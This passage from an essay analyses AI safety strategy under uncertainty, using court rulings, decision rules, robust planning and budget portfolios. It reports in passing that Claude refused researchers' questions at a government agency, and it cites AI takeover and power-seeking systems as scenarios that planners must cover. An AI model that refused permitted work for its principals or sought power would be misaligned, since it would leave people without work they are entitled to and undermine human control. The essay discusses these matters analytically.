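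The appeals court's reasons matter more for AI safety than the result. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model, since the training could limit what the military could do with it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. The court accepted the department's fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the second law required malicious intent too.

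By mid-November, one designation remained in force, a permanent injunction blocked the other, and Anthropic was challenging the appeals court's ruling. The department had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all its work with Anthropic, but contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. These measures have not come close to destroying the company, and METR found that it was improving its models faster than before.

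However, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the precedent could let the government use a power meant for hostile or compromised suppliers against any American supplier whose restrictions get in its way. A laboratory that trains its models to refuse certain orders, or publicly promises never to allow certain uses, now has to weigh the risk of losing the government and its contractors as customers.

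The table shows how each contingency would probably affect the main strategies.

| Strategy | War or blockade over Taiwan | Washington turns on a leading laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Pause treaty | Out of reach during the fighting | Little direct effect, but such a government is unlikely to propose limits on itself |
| Pacing | The chip shortage slows laboratories down, but governments demand speed | Harder: a laboratory that holds back may lose contracts to one that doesn't |
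| Transparency and audit rules | Harder, because wartime governments want secrecy | Harder: officials could use a laboratory's honest reports of refusals against it |
| Nationalised project | More popular, but short of new chips | Easier to threaten, harder to staff if researchers object |
| Technical alignment research | Less computing power, perhaps more time | The military may reject models that refuse orders on principle |
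| Deterrence by threat of sabotage | Weaker: the two sides may already be attacking each other | Little effect |
| Resilience | More urgent and easier to fund | Harder for agencies that lose access to good defensive tools |

The two contingencies change the available strategies in different ways. A war would rule out the treaty, though a chip shortage would at the same time achieve some of what the treaty was meant to achieve. The dispute with Anthropic hardly affects diplomacy, but it weakens strategies that depend on a laboratory being free to refuse its own government. A planner can respond to both by keeping several options open, which does not require a preference for risk.

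### The logistic success curve

The case for high-variance strategies comes from a different source, namely pessimism. Its best-known mathematical form is the logistic success curve, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses to describe humanity's chances with AI. Let *x* stand for how favourable the situation is, counting everything from the quality of alignment research to the competence of governments. The chance of success is then

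*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The curve is shaped like a stretched S. It is nearly flat where success is almost impossible or almost certain, and steepest where the probability of success is 50%. Adding a fixed amount to *x* always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting point.

Yudkowsky explained this in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue about a company that wants to build trading drones and hasn't thought about security. A friend of the project hopes that good advice could raise its chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. The security expert answers that the odds against it are about 1,000,000 to 1, and that advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, so the chance would still round to 0%. The same fivefold improvement would raise a 15% chance to about 47%.

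A gamble might be equally likely to raise *x* by 2 or lower it by 2. Raising *x* by 2 multiplies the odds of success by about 7.4, and lowering it by 2 divides them by the same number. The last column gives the smallest chance of raising *x* that would make such a gamble worthwhile if the two results were not equally likely.

| Chance without the gamble | If it succeeds | If it fails | Average at even odds | Chance of winning needed |
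|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 0.7% | 14% | 16% |
| 20% | 65% | 3% | 34% | 27% |
| 50% | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 97% | 35% | 66% | 73% |

At even odds, such a gamble always moves the average chance of success towards 50%. It nearly triples the chances of someone who starts at 5%, who has little to lose, but costs someone who starts at 80% 14 points. A pessimist at 5% should even accept a gamble that fails five times out of six, which an optimist at 80% would find reckless. The two could agree about the gamble's effect on *x* and still disagree about whether to take it. At least on this curve, people's preference for variance therefore depends on how bad they think the default is.

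### Dying with dignity

Yudkowsky has argued against desperate gambles, even though he thinks the default chance of survival is close to 0%. On 1 April 2022 he announced, only half joking, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, so people should aim to fail with as much dignity as possible. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, with each doubling of the odds earning one point. Someone whose work improves the odds from 1:1,000,000 to 1:500,000 therefore earns a point, although the probability still looks like zero.

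Yudkowsky warned that people who face terrible odds tend to assume whatever would make their favourite scheme work, reasoning that everyone is doomed otherwise, and then do the same at the next obstacle. If someone makes three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is one in a thousand. He thought this reasoning could justify risking everything on an improbable assumption once at most. He also thought that schemes that look moderately promising in an untested field usually have almost no chance of working, and that they take resources from people who are preparing to use good luck they can't foresee.

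These warnings are compatible with the curve. The pessimist at 5% needs a real 16% chance of a large improvement, and Yudkowsky warns that desperate people are bad at judging whether they have one.

His scoring system also treats gambles differently from the curve. A gamble that is equally likely to raise or lower *x* by 2 leaves the expected number of dignity points unchanged, even when it nearly triples the chance of survival. A reader of the post compared a fixed 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble that is equally likely to result in a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The gamble gives humanity a better overall chance, 0.55%, but the average of its two log odds corresponds to only about 0.3%, so someone trying to maximize dignity points would choose the fixed 0.5%.

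Yudkowsky replied that the long-run aim is still to raise the probability of survival, and that dignity is a guide for the short run. A sensible gambler who expects many more bets doesn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling his money, because losing would shut him out of the later ones. That answer depends on there being later bets, so if AI research is automated in 2027 and few chances to improve the odds remain, the reason for playing safe weakens and a pessimist has to think directly about the probability of survival.

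Paul Christiano rejected most of the post's factual claims but liked its unit, because it lets optimists and pessimists agree on what a piece of work is worth. A research breakthrough might cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The first is a drop of ten percentage points and the second a drop of one, but both roughly double the odds of survival.

### Playing to your outs

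Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, accepted the aim but disliked the slogan. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he borrowed an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will almost certainly lose. The player does better to work out which cards, called outs, could still win the game if drawn, and to play as if one of them were coming.

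Ladish thought he and Yudkowsky had the same strategy and differed only in mindset. Someone playing to win keeps looking for opportunities, whereas "dying" suggests giving up. He reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing so often that every plan would fail. He also told readers not to bet on a particular clever scheme. Most of the work might be looking for outs, such as better alignment methods or policies that would allow more time. He also considered it reasonable to work on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts would probably fail.

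The replies focused on how a card game differs from the world. A Magic player can often count their outs, the cards that would save them, but people working on AI don't know all of theirs, and a bold move might destroy one they haven't noticed. One out may be that the situation is less bad than it seems, in which case a desperate move makes things worse.

Suppose a planner thinks the default chance of success is equally likely to be 5% or 80%, which gives 42.5% overall. The gamble would raise the 5% to 14% but lower the 80% to 66%, so the overall chance would fall to 40%. If the planner instead treated 42.5% as a single starting point on the curve, the gamble would wrongly appear to raise the chance of success to about 47%. An overall estimate below 50% is therefore not enough to justify a gamble. Planners also need to ask how likely it is that the optimists are right.

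Other readers worried that the advice doesn't suit a whole community. A hundred people who each play to their own outs may work against one another, and just a few people with dangerous plans can do serious damage. Ladish answered that people drawn to rash and destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. He thought the larger problem was that too few people were trying to think of good plans.

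In the years that followed, MIRI looked to governments and the public for what Ladish calls an out, and did not turn to reckless schemes. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over its own research.

### Do short timelines favour variance?

Siméon Campos made a similar recommendation for a different reason at the end of 2022, when he compared strategies for AGI before and after 2030. He was 75% confident that the best strategies would have more variance if AGI came within five to ten years. He based this on a shortage of time rather than despair. People with decades can try many approaches and wait for the safe, slow ones to work, but people with a few years have to act on what they already know.

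He gave two modest examples. Suppose a funder wants a vital organisation to exist and has found founders who are good but not ideal. The funder might wait two years for better ones if AGI is far off, but should probably pay for the organisation now if AGI is near. Likewise, an organisation thinking of moving into AI governance should not spend years first working out exactly what to do.

One critic was "extremely worried" by plays for variance. He argued that they look good mainly to people who treat their timeline as a single date. If AGI may come in five years or in twenty, a rushed action has to do more good in the early case than harm in the late one, and he thought this would rarely be true for anyone with a suitably wide forecast. Campos agreed that large funders should plan for the whole range, but thought individuals and small organisations didn't have the resources to. He said his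 advice was not for everyone, and that he had included it because he thought people in AI governance were too cautious.

They were partly talking about different things. If Campos's imperfect founders fail, the funder has lost some money and other people have lost two years of work, but little else changes. A failed attempt to frighten governments into action might leave them hostile to AI safety for a decade. Both actions have uncertain results, but the downside of funding the founders is limited and falls mostly on the people who chose to take the risk. Short timelines are a good reason to accept more risks of that kind, but they do not make it safer to take risks that could harm everyone else.

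### When anyone can act alone

In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides independently whether to take it. Even if their judgements are unbiased, the group will act too often, because the most optimistic person effectively decides for everyone.

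Suppose five groups can each publish a detailed demonstration of how to attack a power grid with AI, hoping to shock governments into regulating it. Publication would actually do harm, with a value of −1. Each group estimates this value independently, with a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and publishes if its estimate is positive. Each group has about a 16% chance of publishing. But the chance that at least one of the five publishes is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%, and with twenty groups it is 97%.

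The curse is worse for actions whose effects are highly uncertain. If the standard deviation of the error is 2, the chance that at least one of the five groups publishes rises from 58% to 84%, even though publishing is no more harmful. The value of high-variance strategies is usually the hardest to estimate, so someone is especially likely to overestimate one and pursue it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed a principle of conformity, under which people in this position defer to some extent to the group. If the five groups voted and followed the majority, the chance of publication in the first example would fall to about 3%, while a good idea with a value of +1 would still be approved about 97% of the time. Voting works this well only if the groups make independent mistakes. Five organisations whose staff read the same forums and take money from the same funder may all be wrong together.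 The curse can also make a group do too little, because when any one member can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides.

A failed gamble can also damage unrelated plans. One commenter on Ladish's post spoke of burning the "coordination commons", the shared trust that allows people to work together. For example, a campaign that deceived lawmakers might help its own bill this year but make those lawmakers unwilling to listen to honest researchers next year. Suppose a scheme has a 10% chance of raising the overall probability of success by 20 percentage points, and a 90% chance of lowering it by five points because others lose credibility. The expected gain is 2 points and the expected loss is 4.5, so the scheme lowers the probability of success by 2.5 points on average. The people behind it may not notice, since the harm falls on everyone else.

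### How much depends on the curve

The argument for gambling at low odds relies on the lower half of the curve bending upwards. Christiano gave one reason why it might. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of research passes some threshold, and that quality varies around an average according to the bell-shaped logistic distribution. Raising the average by a given amount then adds the same amount to the log odds of success wherever the threshold lies. A threshold is plausible for some problems, since a method that controls a superintelligent system almost completely may be little better than one that doesn't control it at all.

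Other problems have no such threshold. In Cotton-Barratt's model, the chance of a solution rises with the logarithm of effort, so returns diminish from the start. A gamble equally likely to cut total effort by half or raise it by half would then lower the chance of success, however small that chance was. Resilience may be more like this, because protecting one city's power grid is useful even if the next city's grid is unprotected. A pessimist might therefore be right to take risks in alignment research but not in protecting power grids.

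The equal steps up and down are also an assumption. Yudkowsky himself doubts that pleasant surprises are as common as unpleasant ones in a new and difficult field, and it is much easier to do great damage than to solve alignment. The curve also shows only the chance of success, not how good each success would be. If some successes are far better than others, as Forethought supposes, a gamble that raises the chance of survival by handing power to a few people may still not be worth taking.

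### Actions that might do harm or good

For some actions, nobody can say whether the expected effect is positive, because there are specific reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. She distinguishes it from cases where the unknown effects are symmetrical. Helping a child who has fallen over might somehow lead to a tyrant's rise, but so might walking past, and there is no reason to think either more likely, so one can ignore both possibilities.

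AI safety has many complex cases. Open Philanthropy gave millions of dollars to OpenAI when it was a small nonprofit. The grant may have brought more attention to safety at an important laboratory, or it may have helped start the race that safety researchers now fear. Warning the public about AGI could lead to regulation, but Campos worried in 2022 that it could also persuade governments to build AGI themselves.

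Some effective altruists apply the argument to AI safety as a whole. They point out that a surviving humanity might spread factory farming to other planets or create vast numbers of suffering digital minds, so even preventing extinction could turn out badly. One concluded that people should spread their efforts across several causes. A critic replied that this doesn't follow. Someone who thinks AI safety is slightly more likely to help than to harm has a reason to give it some support, but someone with no view on whether it helps or harms has no more reason to support it than to oppose it. Once distant effects count, the same doubt applies to almost every other cause and to doing nothing, so it cannot be a special objection to AI safety or an argument for caution.

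People who can't defend a single probability for a gamble may still be able to give a range. Suppose they agree only that a scheme has between a 10% and a 30% chance of raising *x* by 2, and will otherwise lower it by 2. Somebody who starts at 5% needs at least a 16% chance of success, which lies inside the range, so they can't tell from the range whether to take the gamble. Somebody who starts at 80% needs at least 73% and can turn the scheme down without knowing the exact probability.

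## Decision rules when the odds are disputed

A range of probabilities can settle some choices, such as the optimist's refusal to gamble. When it can't, or when several parties have to decide together and will never agree on the odds, people need another decision rule. Decision theorists have proposed several, which can lead to different choices in the same problem.

The table shows how this happens with three strategies and three worlds in which AI might arrive. In one world the United States and China are willing to cooperate, in another they are hostile rivals, and in the last AI progresses slowly enough for most institutions to keep up. The columns for these worlds give each strategy's chance of a good outcome. Those chances are invented, and the remaining columns follow from them.

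| Strategy | Cooperation possible | Hostile rivalry | Slow progress | Average | Worst case | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty push | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.80 | **0.68** | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Laboratory rules and research | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 | **0.25** |
| National project | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | **0.55** | 0.40 |

### Four rules

Someone who maximises expected value multiplies a strategy's chance of success in each world by the probability of that world, then adds up the results. If the three worlds are equally likely, the result is the average, and the treaty comes out slightly ahead. People with no idea of the odds sometimes assume equal ones, but the answer then depends on how they divide up the future. A planner might split hostile rivalry into two worlds, one with a war over Taiwan and one without, and leave the chances of success the same in both.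 If all four worlds are then treated as equally likely, the treaty's average falls to 0.59 and laboratory rules move ahead with 0.63.

A more cautious planner compares the strategies only by their worst results and chooses the national project, which never does worse than 0.55. This rule needs no probabilities, but the choice can depend entirely on a far-fetched world. Suppose the planner adds a world in which nobody can make superintelligence safe, and the chance of a good outcome is 0.03 with a treaty, 0.02 with laboratory rules and 0.01 with a national project. That is now the worst world for every strategy, so the treaty wins by one percentage point, however unlikely the world is. If all three chances were zero, the rule would rate the strategies equally. This can paralyse people who work on extinction risk, because under every plan they consider there is some world in which everyone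 dies.

Regret is the gap between a strategy's result in a given world and the best result available there. A treaty push that runs into hostile rivalry has a regret of 0.30, because it has a 0.30 chance where the national project would have had 0.60. A planner who minimises the greatest regret chooses laboratory rules, whose regret is never more than 0.25. Adding the hopeless world would not change this choice, because the strategies' results differ little there.

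However, the least-regret choice can depend on options that nobody would pick. Suppose the new Democratic Congress refuses to fund a national project, so the planner no longer considers it. The best available result under hostile rivalry is now 0.50, which reduces the treaty's greatest regret to 0.20. The treaty now beats laboratory rules, although the prospects of both are unchanged.

The least demanding rule is to accept any strategy whose chance of a good outcome meets a threshold in every world, a version of what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. If the threshold is 0.5, laboratory rules and the national project both pass, and the planner can choose between them on other grounds, such as cost or whether allies would object. This rule suits a coalition whose members disagree about the odds but agree on what would be good enough. The threshold is hard to set, however, since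 all three strategies pass at 0.3 and none passes at 0.6. Many people would also not accept a 50% chance of a good outcome if the alternative might be extinction.

### The odds a choice implies

Bayesians, who treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, object that nobody escapes the odds by adopting a different rule. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions of consistency chooses as if they were maximising expected value under some set of probabilities. (Savage had himself proposed the least-regret rule a few years earlier.)

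In the table, the treaty does better than laboratory rules by 0.25 if cooperation is possible, and worse by 0.20 under hostile rivalry. The two do equally well if progress is slow. The treaty therefore has the higher expected value only if

0.25 × P(cooperation) > 0.20 × P(rivalry)

To justify choosing the treaty over laboratory rules, the cooperative world has to be at least 0.8 times as likely as the hostile one, whatever the chance of slow progress. A minister who backs laboratory rules over the treaty is acting as though cooperation were less likely than that, even if she refuses to name any odds. Someone who backs the national project is acting as though the chance of hostile rivalry met a threshold of between 60% and 67%, depending on how the remaining probability is divided.

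A choice like this does imply something about the odds, as Bayesians say, but people can agree on a choice more easily than on a forecast. A minister who thinks cooperation is as likely as hostility and one who thinks it is twice as likely can both support the treaty without settling their disagreement. They would have to settle it only if one of them thought cooperation was less than 0.8 times as likely as hostility. A group of governments also has no single degree of belief from which to calculate an expected value.

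Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, have a more basic objection to using odds. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their work, they argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe lack a meaningful foundation such as the accident records that insurers use to set prices. That is a good reason to distrust a policy that makes sense only if the risk is exactly 10%, but a weaker objection to calculating the 0.8, which just shows what someone would have to believe to prefer the treaty.

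### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making applies the same idea to problems that are too large for a table. It grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of combat. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the British fleet needed about two months to get there, and everyone knew which forces would fight. Sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations were for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics asked how insight from an untrustworthy model could be useful. The later answer was that people can use a model to find the conditions under which a plan would fail, even if the model can't predict the future.

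Before running anything, the parties list their goals, the actions they could take, the things they can't control and the ways in which all these affect one another. They then work through four steps, usually more than once:

1. Propose a strategy, which may simply be the plan that somebody already favours.
2. Run it through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain inputs.
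3. Search the results for the few conditions that best separate the futures where the strategy fails from those where it succeeds.
4. Revise the strategy to deal with those conditions, compare it with the alternatives and test it again.

RAND researchers used an early version to study climate policy. They compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both together and neither. Their simulation had 30 uncertain inputs, including how quickly new technology would get cheaper and how readily businesses would copy one another. They tested each option in 1,611 simulated futures. All of these futures matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions differed by up to a factor of ten by the middle of the next century.

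The tax alone did best if climate damage was low and new technology spread easily, and the combination usually did best otherwise. The combination was also the safer choice, because it was only slightly worse than the tax in some futures and much better in the others. The researchers then had a computer search for futures that would contradict this conclusion. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no plausible ones.

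Lempert hopes this way of working can repair the broken conversations between experts, officials and the public, since people with different views of the future can test solutions together. But they still have to decide what they mean by robust. One measure is how often each strategy in the table has the highest expected value across every possible way of dividing the probability among the three worlds. The treaty does in 56% of these divisions, laboratory rules in 31% and the national project in 13%. The treaty is the most robust strategy by that measure, but laboratory rules are the most robust by least regret. A Bayesian would add that counting every division equally is itself a guess about the odds.

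The more serious problem for AI is that suitable models do not exist. The climate researchers could discard any simulated future that did not fit fifty years of data, but nobody has data on past transitions to superintelligence. Supporters of the method reply that an exploratory model does not have to be accurate, because its purpose is to show which assumptions lead to which results. That is fair, but the conclusions then cover only the futures that the model's builders thought to include. For example, if AI systems obeyed their owners in all 10,000 simulated futures, a plan could pass every test and still end in an AI takeover.

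### Plans that change on a signal

Planners can often make a strategy more robust by deciding in advance when they will change it. In the climate study, the carbon tax rose every year but dropped back to its starting level in a recession, and the subsidy ended once the new technology had either caught on or clearly failed.

Dutch water policy researchers developed this into a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners first estimate the conditions under which each action would stop working, such as the sea level at which a flood barrier would no longer protect a city. They then map which other actions would still be available at that point and how long each would take to prepare. They start with actions that keep good options open, and monitor signs that a change is approaching.

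Supporters of the treaty push could revise it in the same way. It does badly under hostile rivalry, so they could draft laboratory rules while the talks continue and switch to them if either government walks out. Suppose the extra work lowers the chance of a good outcome under cooperation from 0.95 to 0.90. Under hostile rivalry, suppose the chance is 0.50 if the switch comes in time and 0.25 if it comes too late. With an 80% chance of switching in time, the overall chance under hostile rivalry is 0.45. The average then rises to 0.72 and the greatest regret falls to 0.15, both better than for any of the three original plans. The revised plan's worst case is still lower than that of laboratory rules or the national project.

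These gains depend on switching in time. If the chance of that were below 40%, the revised plan would have a lower average than the plain treaty push and greater regret than laboratory rules.

If-then commitments apply triggers to AI development. A laboratory might promise that if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until certain safeguards are in place. People who disagree about timelines can accept the same promise, because it provides protection in time if the capability arrives next year, and should impose no burden until the capability arrives if that is decades away.

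Governments could make similar commitments about the automation of AI research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that the United States specify in advance the level of automation at which severe risks become likely. If AI passed that level, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The proposal warns that this kind of pacing will be impossible without preparation now, and that an unprepared government might respond to a public backlash with badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

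A trigger is useful only if people can tell when it has been reached. METR found that Anthropic had "plausibly" crossed its own early warning threshold, and a finding that uncertain makes an if-then commitment hard to apply. Anyone whose plans would suffer has a reason to argue that the threshold is still some way off. A company under pressure from competitors may also rewrite its commitment before the trigger is reached.

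Even a clear trigger fails if AI advances faster than people can respond. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, and a law takes 18 months to pass and enforce. Task length would double four and a half times in those 18 months, so the trigger would have to be set at about one twenty-third of the dangerous level. The evidence of danger would be weak at that point, and lawmakers might not act on it. A laboratory that could stop within a month could wait until its models reached 84% of the dangerous level. Slow institutions therefore have to act on weaker evidence than fast ones, and a sudden jump in capability could leave neither with enough time to respond.

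Some responses could be automatic. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems. Data centres could have similar circuit-breakers for AI accidents, which would be fairly cheap to build in advance and easy to reset after a false alarm. A deliberate attack is harder to handle because officials have to authorise a response and keep it going until they can verify that the danger has passed. If no institution could respond in time, a planner should judge the treaty push as if it could not be changed later.

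### Attempts to apply this to AI

Nobody seems to have completed a full study of this kind on AI strategy. Since 2022, a few people who know the methods have proposed using them for AI governance. Some sketched simulations in which governments, companies and the public each follow their own rules, but didn't run them. A more recent proposal is for a shared model that think tanks could adapt to their own needs. It would generate tens of thousands of futures by varying, for example, whether TSMC's factories survive a Chinese attack, whether the US government has stockpiled chips and whether the Dutch government restricts exports of chipmaking machines. A think tank could then see which combinations would make its preferred policy fail and prepare an alternative for them.

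Think tanks may not have the staff to use the proposed model, and those that did use it would share its blind spots. Governments and companies also keep the most useful signposts secret, so a warning might arrive only when it was already time to act.

RAND has published results from tests that use people instead of a computer. In *Infinite Potential*, participants advise the American president during an invented crisis that is also a signpost on the way to transformative AI. They learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. RAND ran this scenario six times and reported what the groups discussed and decided. It also ran a companion exercise about a loss of control over AI four times. These exercises can reveal how officials might react and what they would find they lacked, but not whether the groups' decisions would have worked.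 Ten sessions also cover far fewer futures than a computer can.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to AGI as a series of games and works out the likely actions and payoffs. When Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or misalignment, the players may have reason to cooperate on nonproliferation. This result follows from the payoffs Root chose and isn't a test across many possible futures.

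RAND's two broadest papers on AGI strategy present arguments but no tests. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to make building this possible. The two conditions depend on each other. The proposal resembles the threshold rule because it sets conditions for an acceptable future and leaves the choice of strategy open.

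Yuan (2026), who introduced a Chinese edition of the paper at Fudan University, thought its most striking point was that Washington and Beijing both want to prevent any future in which they could no longer decide their own course. That gives them a reason to talk, but it doesn't settle what either should do, because each might conclude that building AGI first would best protect its self-determination.

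The other paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends a definite strategy. It starts from the danger of an all-out race in which each side expects the winner to gain a lasting advantage. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against AI-enabled military threats. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep as many long-term options as possible. They drew inspiration from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

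Rideout tries neither to win the race nor to slow it down, so it might appeal to people who disagree about those goals. It would probably do well under hostile rivalry, but someone who mainly fears misaligned AI would object that it does nothing to gain time for alignment research. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threatening preventive war. That would do more to reassure the other side, but it also needs its cooperation.

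Uncertainty may be a reason not to bet on winning the race. New methods keep upsetting predictions about how much computing power AI needs, and neither government can know how much of its work the other has already seen. Chinese hackers, for example, spent years inside American infrastructure before investigators discovered them in 2023. Better information might not make the race safer, because a government that became certain it was losing might attack while it still could. This argument implies that both sides should work on verification and defensive technology, which they can start without giving up their present positions. But no model supports the argument, and a frightened government might respond to the same uncertainty by racing faster.

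### Resilience

Resilience is the policy with the best claim to work across different views of AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor propose it as the main approach to catastrophic risks, alongside a deliberate effort to reduce uncertainty. They describe their gradual future as the median outcome but give no probabilities. They also warn that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. This argument from regret also applies in reverse, because people would have far more to regret if they planned for an ordinary technology and got an AI takeover.

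Their list includes protecting democratic institutions, building up the skills and powers needed for defence, and measures that help whatever course AI follows. It also includes some measures that assume AI will stay under human control. These are not robust in the relevant sense, because they could fail in the scenario that worries people who fear takeover.

Support for a policy from someone who rejects its premise is better evidence. The essay *AI is not normal technology* criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for inferring from gradual effects that AI is like earlier technologies. Its author still thinks their policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders must not slow down while attackers get faster. But the author also considers it critical that the United States and the West keep control of AI's direction, which Chinese supporters of resilience would not accept. Supporters of the same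 broad policy may therefore disagree about whom it should protect.

Jackson (2026) also makes an argument from competition in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, because companies are putting unpredictable systems into infrastructure that is already too complicated for anyone to foresee every failure. A country should therefore care about the benefits of AI that remain after subtracting the damage from accidents. Suppose one country gets advanced AI two years before another. Each gains 100 a year from it, but the first loses 40 a year to accidents and the second loses only 20. The second country catches up eight years after the first got AI, when each has accumulated a net 480, and then pulls ahead.

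Jackson's case rests on four hypothetical scenarios, not on measurements or a computer model. All four assume that AI brings large benefits, and they differ only in the type and cost of the accidents. The slower country would also have to survive the first eight years. If the leader could use its two-year head start to dominate everyone else, the later savings would not matter.

Officials and their advisers have started to look for specific measures. A report by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting at which two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, discussed warning signs and "no-regrets" actions with experts. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* describes a similar search for investments that would help society even if no new risk appeared. The researchers agree that people must develop crisis tools and plans long before the crisis. Strictly, an action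 involves no regret only if it is the best use of the money in every scenario, and few actions are. Better-defended hospitals would be useful with or without dangerous AI, but if AI progresses slowly, the money might have done more good elsewhere.

Some measures described as resilience are also more divisive than they sound. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan advises policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion", where diffusion means spreading the use of AI through the economy. Wider use might give people practice in handling failures. But by Jackson's reasoning it would also create more places for accidents to start, and someone who expected AI systems to seek power would not want them running the electricity grid.

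A government can add better defences to a treaty push, laboratory rules or a national project, which is a large part of why resilience has such broad support. For the same reason, agreeing on resilience doesn't help the government choose among the three. If stronger defences raised every chance in the table by 0.03, the four rules would rank the strategies as before, except that some strategies might now clear the threshold.

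## Portfolios of strategies

A government may have to choose between a treaty push, laboratory rules and a national project, but the people who care about AI safety can back different ones. The essayist's fourth belief is that they should. No fixed plan suits every future, so they need a portfolio of strategies.

Uncertainty justifies a portfolio only if the hundredth million dollars spent on a strategy does less good than the first. Suppose a community has $100 million, and each million adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome if spent on a treaty campaign and 0.01 if spent on resilience. If those rates stay constant, the community should spend everything on the campaign, which adds two points, while an even split adds only 1.5. This holds even if the treaty would be useless in half of all futures, because the 0.02 is an average across all of them.

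### Splitting a budget between worlds

Returns usually do diminish. Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, under which each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success, can divide money between strategies as well as between early and late AI. Suppose strategy *i* helps only in world *i*, which has probability *pᵢ*, and the community spends *xᵢ* on it. If a doubling is worth the same in every world, the community should maximise

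*p*₁ log *x*₁ + *p*₂ log *x*₂ + … + *pₙ* log *xₙ*

One more dollar for strategy *i* adds an amount proportional to *pᵢ*/*xᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability that the strategy's world is the real one and *xᵢ* is the spending on it. If this ratio is higher for one strategy than for another, moving money to the strategy with the higher ratio improves the total. At the best split, the ratio is therefore the same for every strategy, and each strategy's share of the budget equals *pᵢ*.

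Suppose there is a 20% chance that the United States and China will cooperate, a 50% chance of hostile rivalry, and a 30% chance of slow progress. Dividing $100 million among strategies for these three worlds in proportion to their probabilities gives them $20 million, $50 million and $30 million. The split doesn't have to be exact. If each doubling of a strategy's funding adds five percentage points to the chance of success in its world, dividing the money equally lowers the overall chance of success by only half a point compared with the proportional split. Putting $90 million into the strategy for rivalry and $5 million into each of the others lowers it by almost four points. People who disagree about the odds can therefore agree on a rough division, provided that nobody insists on spending very little on a world that others think likely.

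The shares apply to everyone's combined spending. Suppose other people have already put $10 million into the strategy for cooperation, $45 million into the one for rivalry and $25 million into the one for slow progress. A donor with the last $20 million should give $10 million to the strategy for cooperation and $5 million to each of the other two. Half her money goes to the strategy for the least likely world because the other two strategies have nearly reached their shares.

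An investor diversifies to make her returns steadier. Losing half her savings would hurt her more than gaining the same amount would please her, so she accepts a lower average return in exchange for less risk. A community that wants the highest chance of a good outcome gains nothing from steadiness itself. It should prefer a gamble that gives an average 41% chance of a good outcome to a certain 40% chance, and it spreads its money across strategies only because doing so raises the average.

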